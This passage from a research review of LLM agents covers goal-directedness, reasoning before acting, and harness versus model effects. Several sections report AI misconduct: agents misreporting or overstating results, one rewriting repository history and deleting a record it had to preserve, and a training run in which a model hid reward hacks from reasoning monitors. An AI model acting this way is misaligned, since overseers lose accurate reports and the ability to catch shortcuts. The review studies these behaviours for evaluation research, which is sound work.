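where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from choosing at random, and R* is the score the model could reach by making full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means that it does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. For example, if random choices build towers averaging 15 cm, the model averages 17 cm and its abilities would allow 18 cm, then GD is 2/3.

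Finding R* is the difficult part. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement contains random error. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded how far off it was. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. This builder's average score was R*. Other tasks required the models to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers despite random disruptions, or to do all of this with blocks they had to measure first.

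They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but went ahead with a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. On the task with disruptions, they made mistakes but scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed.

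The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the formula measures a fairly stable trait. When Gemini 2.0 Flash was encouraged to "really go for it", its towers improved but remained well short of R*.

These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, though researchers could apply the same method to them. The method assumes that a model performs as well as it can on the small tasks. If it doesn't, R* is too low and GD too high. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. A model that stops measuring early may be balancing the goal in its prompt against a goal of brevity from its training. The formula covers only the goal in the prompt, so researchers can't use it to tell whether a model has goals of its own.

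*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal representations as well as the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The model had to find its way across a grid to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change its performance, as one would expect if it was responding to the task rather than to the grid's appearance.

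A useless key sometimes distracted the model. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from text about games that keys matter, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. The association came from outside the prompt, but the evidence is far from enough to call it a goal of the model's own.

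They also trained a small, separate network to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activations. The reconstructions were rough, but they usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Many failures may therefore have come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal, and a success rate can't distinguish between these causes.

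The reconstruction alone doesn't show that the model used this picture to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they regard the causal link as unproven. They also found that the picture changed as the model reasoned. They could identify about 75% of the squares correctly from its activations before it wrote out its reasoning, and about 60% afterwards. Over the same interval, the accuracy of predicting its next move rose from about 42% to 66%.

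## Whether reasoning before acting makes a better agent

In Arghal and colleagues' grid experiment, the model's next move became easier to predict once it had written out its reasoning. The reasoning may have helped determine the move, but it didn't necessarily improve it. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent has to reason. Liu and colleagues treat reasoning as an agent's central mechanism, while van Duijn and colleagues require only that an agent acts, observes the effects and adapts.

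Part of this disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. If it covers anything that improves a decision before the agent commits to it, as in Plaat and colleagues' survey, almost every competent agent reasons by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether agents do better when the model writes out intermediate steps before it acts.

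### ReAct and its comparisons

Most current models are trained to reason before acting. In 2022, researchers had to obtain this behaviour with a prompt. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) did so by adding "thoughts" to the actions an agent could choose. If A is the set of actions the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, a ReAct agent chooses from A ∪ L. An action from A returns an observation, while a thought from L only adds text to the context for the next choice.

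The prompt contained a few examples written by people, and the model, Google's PaLM-540B, continued in the same format. When the task was to answer a question, every step had a thought, an action and an observation. For example, the agent might write that it needed to find a person's birthplace, search Wikipedia for the person, and receive the first five sentences of the article. Tasks in a household game and on a simulated shopping site can take many more actions, so there the model chose when to write a thought.

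Yao and colleagues then removed the thoughts from the examples to get an agent that only acted, and removed the actions and observations to get a model that only reasoned. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method got right.

| Method | HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | FEVER (checking claims) | ALFWorld (household game) | WebShop (shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | Not tested | Not tested |
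| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reasoning only, majority vote of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

Adding reasoning to actions improved scores on all four tests. The household scores are for the best of six prompts, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only prompt. Letting a model act when it could already reason was less useful. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored below both reasoning alone and answering directly without reasoning or searching. The majority vote beat ReAct by six points on HotpotQA and came within half a point of it on FEVER.

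To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA trajectories. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and none in the ReAct sample. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Unhelpful search results caused another 23% of its failures. The two methods worked best together. When the agent switched to a majority vote among reasoning-only answers after ReAct failed to find an answer, its HotpotQA score rose to 35.1%.

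In the household game, the acting-only agent often lost track of what it had already done. But it finished 45% of the games, so a model can pursue a goal over many steps without writing out any reasoning.

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, repeated the household test with four newer models. They moved all the thoughts in the worked examples to the beginning, so that the model would plan before acting. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 also improved by at least 17 points. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. In another version, they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information about the task. GPT-4 did better with that phrase (36.6%) than with ReAct's thoughts, but Claude Opus dropped to 30%.

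Verma and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the task, since performance fell sharply when the examples came from a different household task. They argue that the content of the thoughts mattered little. Their results for Claude Opus, the strongest of the four models with the original prompt, don't fit that conclusion. A model that plans at the start still reasons before it acts, so their experiment is a better argument against interleaving reasoning with actions than against reasoning before acting.

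### Search, reflection and outside signals

ReAct follows each thought as the model writes it, while Tree of Thoughts compares several before choosing. Liu and colleagues describe this as a search through a tree of partial plans for the path with the highest total estimated value. Suppose an airline agent rates the two steps of each plan for getting a passenger to Chicago:

direct flight: 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1

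connecting flights: 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3

An agent that picks the highest-rated first step starts with the direct flight, while one that searches over both steps finds the connecting flight. The search depends on accurate ratings, which usually come from the same model. It can also back out of a bad plan only before the agent acts on it, because the agent can't undo a step such as cancelling the old ticket.

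In Reflexion, another early method for agents, the agent tries a task, receives a signal that it failed, writes a note about what went wrong, and reads the note before trying again. The signal should come from outside the model, because a model that judges its own work may repeat its mistake.

Current models still have this problem. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models at different "reasoning effort" settings, which control how much computation a model uses for reasoning. At its highest setting, GPT-5.6-sol reported that its answer to a DNA-editing task met a numerical limit, but the benchmark's check found that it didn't. It passed at low effort. On another task, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort, but it also rewrote a code repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to preserve.

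More effort doesn't necessarily make an agent's reports about its work more accurate, either. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 controlled runs by coding agents. When Claude Code was optimising one measure of error, it overstated its results in 83% of runs. Codex did so in about half. Neither rate appeared to fall with more effort.

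### Planning tests

A classical planning problem specifies what each action does, and the task is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, so a program can check any proposed plan. Verma and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 or earlier in which language models failed at such problems. Those studies mostly tested models that weren't trained to reason at length, so they are poor evidence about the limits of current models. The household game uses the same kind of rules, but the agent can't see an object until it reaches the right place.

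*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests newer models on sequences of five tool-using tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the sequences at low effort and all of them at high effort. When conditions drifted during the test, higher effort raised its completion rate from 10% to 90%. Reasoning made the agent much better at reaching the goal, but there was no evidence that it found the most efficient route. The agents searched exhaustively even when the map they had built showed the next step. An airline agent with the same weakness might find the passenger a seat only after checking every flight that day.

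### Varying the amount of reasoning

Early evidence that agents could reason too much came from comparing different runs. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) scored 4,018 trajectories for overthinking and found that agents with higher scores resolved fewer software issues. But a hard issue could cause both the long reasoning and the failure.

Comparing different models can give a misleading picture of whether reasoning helps. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks and found that the models that reasoned more had lower pass rates, with a correlation of about −0.70. But raising each model's effort setting from low to high improved five models, left four about the same and made only one worse.

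More reasoning doesn't always help, however. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1 and o4-mini with less and more reasoning on several agent benchmarks. More reasoning did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 runs. The abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but that figure doesn't support so strong a claim, because accuracy may have stayed the same in some of the 21.

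Other experiments from 2026 varied the limit on reasoning more finely. *Brief Is Better* tested function calling, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tested a web agent, and *Sanzaru* tested teams of agents in a game where each agent had different information and the team had to take the right actions on a bomb.

| Experiment | Least reasoning | More reasoning | Most reasoning |
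|---|---|---|---|
| *Brief Is Better* | None: the baseline | 32 tokens: accuracy 45% above the baseline, in relative terms | 256 tokens: far below the baseline |
| *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* | 256 tokens: 24.3% success | 8,192 tokens: 32.5% | 16,384 tokens: 26% |
| *Sanzaru* | None: 20.4% success | Up to 4,096 tokens: 30.6% | No limit: 59.7% |
| *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash only | Low effort: 13.5% success | Not reported | High effort: 3.0% |

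The best amount of reasoning seems to depend on the task. Choosing a function from a fixed list needs little. With 32 tokens of reasoning, the share of calls to the wrong function fell from 30.5% to 1.5%. With 256 tokens, the model chose the wrong function 28% of the time and invented one that didn't exist another 18% of the time. One of the models, Qwen2.5, always used all the tokens it was allowed, so a higher limit made it keep reasoning even if it had already found the answer.

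The bomb game required much more reasoning. Allowing up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning cut the number of games that ran out of time from 75 to 41 out of 216, but games lost through a wrong action rose from 97 to 109. The limited reasoning helped more teams act, but it did not make their actions more accurate. Removing the limit helped most in the harder games, where several actions had to stay correct as the bomb changed. Success in those games rose from 8.3% with no reasoning to 50% with unlimited reasoning.

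*DeepTool* (2026) also found that allowing more reasoning at each step improved tool use, though the gains shrank as the limit rose. A very low limit could be worse than no reasoning, because it cut the reasoning off before it was useful.

Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse at high effort for a different reason. It had only 20 steps for each computer-use task, and repetitive reasoning used them up. It reached the limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds. A higher limit might have changed the result.

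The most recent large comparison, by Sun and colleagues, also found a case where more effort went with a lower score. On 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at its high effort setting and 73 at the next one up, losing eight tasks and gaining five. But each task ran only once per setting. If each of those 13 tasks had been equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues also ran a separate set of tasks four times and found such reversals about as often as expected by chance. The lower score is therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning hurt the model.

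The evidence on cost is stronger. On software tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest. The model made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7, and the harness had to send a growing history with each one. Turning reasoning off could also raise the cost. GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort to solve the same tasks, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. For an airline, the additional actions would matter most if they changed bookings.

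Higher effort also changes what agents do. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that an agent can spend less of its reasoning on working out an answer from the information it has and more on finding information, checking results and recovering from errors. In Sun and colleagues' software tests, the code's history sometimes contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest. At the highest setting, its success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1% when the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore came from finding existing answers.

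### Whether written reasoning is an accurate report

Even when written reasoning improves an agent's actions, it may not accurately explain them. Reasoning is faithful if it includes the considerations that actually led to the action. An airline agent might book a better flight because it compared Thursday's options in its reasoning, but leave out that it skipped a required identity check.

Yao and colleagues presented ReAct's thoughts as showing people the basis of an agent's decisions, and reported that a person could correct an agent by editing its thoughts. This is evidence that thoughts influence actions, but a thought can influence an action and still omit some of the reasons for it. Similarly, a higher success rate in experiments on reasoning effort doesn't show that the reasoning was honest or complete.

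Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run that trained the model's written reasoning directly. Google checked the run for reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a reward in training without doing the task as intended. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

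If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought hacking had declined. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. The original run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. But penalizing descriptions of shortcuts can always reinforce omitting the description as well as avoiding the shortcut.

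Newer models also solve more problems without visible reasoning, which gives people less text to check.

### What would settle the question

The best test would compare different amounts of reasoning from the same point in a task. *PORA* (2026) takes this approach, judging a longer reasoning allowance by its effect on the final result and on later computation. Its agent learned to use the longer allowance only where it was likely to help. On code and mathematics, the agent did as well as or better than when it always used the longer allowance, with 50.6% fewer tokens on code and 31.2% fewer model requests on mathematics.

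An airline could copy its agent's state just before the agent cancels a ticket and run the copies on a simulated database. Some copies would act at once, and others would reason first. A third group would use as much computation as the reasoning group to look up more information, and a fourth would use it to make a second attempt. If the copies that reasoned made correct bookings most often, reasoning would be valuable in itself, but if the other uses of computation worked as well, the benefit would not be specific to reasoning.

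The test would need about 900 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 85%, which is many more runs than most existing tests use. It should also include tasks of different lengths and difficulty, since a result for single function calls may not apply to a long negotiation with a passenger.

Researchers could test whether the content of an agent's reasoning affects its actions by replacing the reasoning with its opposite or with irrelevant text of the same length. If neither change affected the actions, the content would not be guiding them. To test whether the reasoning is faithful, researchers could offer the agent a shortcut whose use the harness records, then count how often the agent takes it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

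These experiments can't settle how to define an agent. But if agents without written reasoning did as well at the same cost across a wide range of tasks, there would be little reason to make written reasoning part of the definition. If they did worse only on harder tasks, written reasoning would be a useful tool for some agents, like a search function.

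## Whether the ability to act lies in the model, the harness or a group of agents

An agentic LLM needs a model and a harness. Some developers also divide the work among several agents so that, for example, one talks to an airline's passenger while another updates the database. People disagree about which of these to call "the agent", partly because they disagree about where the ability to act comes from. If it comes mainly from the model, a developer could move a good model to another harness and expect similar results, whereas a better harness could make up for a weaker model if the ability comes mainly from the harness. Researchers can test these predictions by changing one part and keeping the rest fixed.

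### Training a model to act

Developers can use the same kind of reinforcement learning to teach a model to act as they use for mathematics problems. The model is the policy π(aₜ | hₜ), the history hₜ is the state, and a tool call or message is the action aₜ. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in nearly the same terms, but without a reward. Training adds a reward R at the end of the run, such as 1 if the airline's database is correct and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to find the parameters that give the highest average reward over many runs.

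DeepSeek introduced a popular method for this, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in 2024 and later used it to train R1. The model attempts the same task G times, and each run i gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / sd(R₁, …, R_G)

Suppose an airline agent attempts the basic economy rebooking four times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43.

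| Run | What the agent does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking, searches Thursday's flights, cancels and rebooks correctly | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | Looks up the booking, searches Thursday's flights, cancels and books the wrong flight | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Searches the wrong date and books a flight for that day | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Cancels before searching and finds no free seat | 0 | −0.58 |

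Training then makes the tokens in run 1 more likely and those in the other runs less likely. It does so by maximising

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

where nᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote in run i, and ρᵢₜ is a token's new probability divided by its probability when the run took place. The clipping limits how far one group of runs can change the model. If ε is 0.2 and a token in run 1 had a probability of 0.40, raising it above 0.48 brings no further benefit. The last term penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, with D measuring the distance and β the strength of the penalty.

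If all four runs succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. On a task the agent completes 5% of the time, this happens in about 81% of groups of four. Developers therefore need tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current model.

GRPO also gives every token in a run the same advantage. In run 2, the agent was right to look up the booking, but training penalises that step as much as the wrong booking. Good steps should still become more likely over many groups, because they occur more often in successful runs, but the signal can be very weak for early steps. Suppose that searching the wrong date lowers the chance of success only from 60% to 50%, because the agent usually notices the mistake. Detecting that effect from final results with 80% probability would take nearly 400 runs with the mistake and as many without it.

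One solution is to reward individual tool calls. In *ToolRL*, Qian and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models to call tools, with a reward based on whether a call had the right format and how well its tool name and arguments matched a reference answer. They reported improvements of 17% over the original models and 15% over models finetuned on worked examples. This is good evidence that training can improve tool use without any change to the harness. But the method requires someone to know the right call in advance, which is often impossible when a task has several good solutions.

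A model can apparently also learn habits that work only with the prompts and tools of the harness it trained in. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models finetuned on one harness's trajectories lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Before finetuning, their scores had varied far less between harnesses.

### Changing the harness around the same model

The argument that the ability to act lies in the harness rests on experiments that run the same model in different harnesses. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with three models on 350 real software issues from GitHub, three times per combination. With Qwen 3.6-flash, the best harness solved 62.8% of the issues and the worst 38.5%. *UniClawBench* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested three harnesses with three models on 400 everyday computer tasks. *Harness-Bench*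 (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, once per combination. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scores when only one part changes.

| Test | Gap between harnesses, same model | Gap between models, same harness |
|---|---|---|
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | 10.2 to 24.3 points | 17.8 to 33.0 points |
| *UniClawBench* | 8.4 to 11.7 points | 9.5 to 11.3 points |
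| *Harness-Bench* | 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 10.9 to 45.6 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores can exaggerate the effect of one bad combination of model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) proposes running every model in every harness several times, then dividing the variation in scores among the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. Applied to the 21 average scores in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, this method attributes about 77% of the variation to the model, 18% to the harness and 5% to their interaction, including any remaining variation between reruns.

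Chen and colleagues' overall pass rates don't support their conclusion that the harness matters more than the model. The same calculation on their nine averages attributes 55% to the model and 44% to the harness. Their conclusion fits some categories of task better. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.5% of tasks with images, audio or video in one harness and 3.7% in another, a larger gap than between any two of the three models in the same harness.

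The shares also depend on which systems researchers include. Chen and colleagues compared harnesses using three strong models. When they ran ten models in one harness, the gap between models rose to 32.3 points. A study of similar models and very different harnesses will make the harness look important, while one of very different models and similar harnesses will make the model look important.

Even a small effect from the harness can change which model appears to be best. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) compares OpenAI's published scores on a test of command-line tasks with scores Anthropic reported from a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent.

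| Model | OpenAI's figures | Anthropic's figures, with mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.0 | About 81 to 83 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 | 82.7 |

GPT-5.5 leads Claude Mythos 5 by about four points in OpenAI's figures and trails it by at least five in Anthropic's. Two competing companies produced these numbers, so other settings may have differed along with the harness. But *MacAgentBench* (2026) found a similar reversal within a single study of tasks on Apple computers. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 58.4% to 39.2% in a basic harness, while Claude scored higher in both of the more elaborate ones, reaching 73.7% in OpenClaw.

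### How a harness helps or hinders a model

Some of the largest effects come from ordinary engineering problems. Zheng and colleagues first connected OpenClaw to their test with very little code, so the model had to write its changes as a "patch", a text format with strict rules about line numbers and context. It solved 19.3% of the issues, and 69.1% of its patches could not be applied. The same model in the same harness solved 71.2% when it could edit the files directly and a program produced the patch. The model could already fix most of the issues, but it couldn't reliably write the fixes in the required format.

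Liu and Han found a smaller problem of the same kind. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes exceeded the maximum response length. Claude Code then prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not. The model exceeded the limit in 34 of OpenCode's runs on one set of tasks, and 33 of those runs failed. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with this model. When Liu and Han raised the limit and reran the affected tasks, OpenCode passed 99 of 146 runs instead of 86, a gain that was not quite statistically significant.

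A harness also affects whether an agent follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving a bank's rules of conduct. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% correctly, the most of the four, when the harness added a reviewer, but 82.1%, the fewest, when the model had to find the rules through a search tool. The choice of harness had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An airline that moved its fare rules from the prompt to a search tool would therefore have to test the change with its own model.

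A more elaborate harness can also lower a model's performance. In *MacAgentBench*, the small InternVL models performed much worse in OpenClaw because its additional instructions interfered with their work. They couldn't produce tool calls in the format it required.

### How much of the difference is chance

Most comparisons of harnesses run each combination of model and harness only once or twice, so random variation between runs can look like an effect of the harness. Liu and Han therefore compared changing the harness with rerunning the same setup, using seven models and three widely used coding harnesses on software issues.

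On the 45 hardest issues, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. Averaged over all seven models, no harness was clearly better than another. On a larger set of 445 issues, two harnesses with the same model usually differed by five points or less.

The agents' behaviour also depended more on the model than on the harness. Liu and Han measured the overlap between the files edited in two attempts at the same issue, where 1 means complete overlap. The average was 0.80 for reruns, 0.79 after a change of harness and 0.74 after a change of model. Claude Opus 5 passed almost the same number of the 45 hard issues when they removed either its file-editing tools or its command-line tool.

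Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found something similar on a much larger scale. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in both a simple shared harness and its developer's own harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they found that the range of scores due to the model was 5.2 times the range due to the harness. Harnesses mattered more on 82 especially hard tasks, where GPT-5.5 passed 28.0% in OpenAI's Codex and 19.5% in the shared harness. Part of this difference arose because the shared harness had no tools for viewing images or searching the web.

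These results are compatible with the larger gaps in *Claw-SWE-Bench*. Zheng and colleagues averaged three runs of each combination over 350 tasks, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points. But they tested general-purpose harnesses of very uneven quality, while Liu and Han chose three mature products built for programming. Once a harness lets the model read, edit and test code without interfering, replacing it with another good one seems to make little difference to the success rate.

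The harness can greatly affect cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a shorter prompt doesn't always save money. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step resends the growing history, so mini-SWE-agent, the simplest harness, used the most tokens.

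### One agent or several at the same cost

A group of agents may do better than one because its members can divide a task, try different approaches at once and check each other's work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by itself and 91.9 in a mode that uses subagents, according to R&D World. But a group usually uses more computation, and a single agent might also improve if it used as much. A useful comparison therefore gives both the same amount of computation.

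Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups of agents in 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. In independent groups, the agents worked separately and the system combined their results. In centralised groups, one agent assigned the work and checked it. Agents in decentralised groups exchanged messages as equals, and hybrid groups combined the centralised and decentralised arrangements. The results depended heavily on the task. A centralised group did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where different agents can examine different parts of a question. Every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in a game where each step depended on earlier ones. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so a small difference can look large when that score is low.

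Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from groups. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that one agent in a group passes to another. If the agents produce M from C alone, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much the second item reveals about the first. Messages can't contain more information about the answer than the material they came from. A single agent that made perfect use of C could write the same messages for itself and then reach the same decision, so it should do at least as well.

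Real models, however, don't use a long context perfectly. A group may also find information that the single agent never had, because its members search different sources. A fair comparison would have to let the single agent run those searches too.

Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts, with equal limits on the tokens used for reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of group, in which two agents debated, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent and the best groups were almost level. Groups did better at the smallest limit, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. A group that worked in sequence also did better than the single agent when the researchers masked 70% of the words in the text or replaced them with random ones. Splitting the work apparently helped the agents separate useful information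 from misleading text.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) studied customer service, which is closer to the airline example. They compared a single agent with a group on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks. One member of the group planned and talked to the customer, another used the database, and a third advised on the rules. Yang and Shi limited the tokens the group could write, based on what the single agent had used. They didn't count tokens the group read towards this limit, because a group has to send many of the same instructions to each member.

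On average, the group's success rate was 28 points lower. Without a limit, the group at best closed this gap, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens. It also did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, although reducing them is the main reason an airline might want a second agent to check the first.

This result is evidence mainly against this particular design, because the planning agent was not given the descriptions of the tools it was giving orders about, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it. A better-designed group might lose by less or even win.

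### How groups fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), which Kim and colleagues cite, identified 14 kinds of failure from records of multi-agent systems at work. Some come from the system's design, as when an agent ignores its role or doesn't know when to stop. Others come from poor communication, as when an agent withholds information or ignores another agent's message. The rest occur when the system doesn't check the result properly before finishing.

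Later studies contain examples of all three. In *UniClawBench*, the coordinating agent in a group called EDICT sometimes forgot its role and did the work itself, so the user paid for several agents without the benefit of cooperation. Other agents lost details when they passed on a task. With each of the three models, EDICT read more tokens and passed fewer tasks than the single-agent OpenClaw. Tran and Kiela found cases in which a group wrote the correct answer while reasoning but left it out of its final response. In Yang and Shi's experiment, many failures came from using up the budget or taking no action.

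How a group checks its work affects how far a mistake spreads. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and centralised groups, in which one agent checked results before combining them, by a factor of 4.4. That is a good reason to include a check, but the airline results show that adding an adviser doesn't guarantee an effective check.

### Whether the results conflict

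Most of the results on groups concern different tasks.

| Task | Several agents compared with one | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis with separable parts | Up to 80.8% better | Kim and colleagues |
| Browsing the web for scattered information | 9.2% better with decentralised agents | Kim and colleagues |
| Planning where each step depends on the last | 39% to 70% worse | Kim and colleagues |
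| Questions that need several facts, with clean text | Level or worse, except at the smallest budget | Tran and Kiela |
| The same questions with heavily corrupted text | Sometimes better | Tran and Kiela |
| Airline, retail and telecom service | 28 points worse on average | Yang and Shi |

Groups of agents seem to help when the agents can work on separate parts of a task and easily combine the results. A passenger's request can rarely be divided this way, because each step of a rebooking depends on the one before. Splitting the steps among agents creates more chances to lose a detail such as the fare type.

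The one real conflict is over when groups help. Kim and colleagues propose that groups help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. Yang and Shi tested two combinations where this rule predicted a gain, and the group scored 13 and 22 points lower than the single agent. The rule may not apply to conversations with customers, or the flaw in Yang and Shi's group may have hidden a benefit. Their data were too uncertain to show whether the group did worse relative to the single agent as the single agent improved.

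The choice between one agent and several is also partly a choice of harness. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes subagents in its definition of a harness, because code still builds each model's prompt and carries out its actions. By this definition, a group of agents built from one model is that model in a more complicated harness. The definition fits less well if the agents use different models or belong to different companies, since no single harness then controls them all.

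### An experiment that would divide the credit

Comparing several models in several harnesses is a good start, because it can distinguish a weak model or harness from a bad match between the two. Zhang and colleagues measure the match by subtracting the average effects of the model and the harness from the result of each pairing. They apply this method to the share of runs that finish properly, but it also works for success rates. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, the average score was 66.4%. Qwen 3.6-flash averaged 12.9 points below that across all harnesses, and the GenericAgent harness averaged 8.8 points below it across all models. If these effects simply added up, the two together would have scored about 44.7%. They scored 38.5%, so about six points of the shortfall came from the pairing.

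Existing comparisons mostly test finished models, so they can't show whether the skills a model learned in training carry over to other harnesses or depend on the one it was trained in. To find out, researchers could train a model with GRPO in one harness and test it before and after training, both in that harness and in an unfamiliar one. A much smaller gain in the unfamiliar harness would suggest that some of the skills depend on the training harness.

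| | Harness used in training | Unfamiliar harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 48% |
| After training | 70% | 55% |

Training would have added 20 points in the familiar harness and 7 in the other. So about 7 points of the gain would have carried over to the other harness, and the remaining 13 would have depended on using the model with the familiar one.

The same experiment could treat a group of agents as one more harness. The group and the single agent would need the same budget and tools, and another version of the single agent would spend any unused budget on second attempts. Some tasks should divide into separate parts, some should not, and some should involve a customer.

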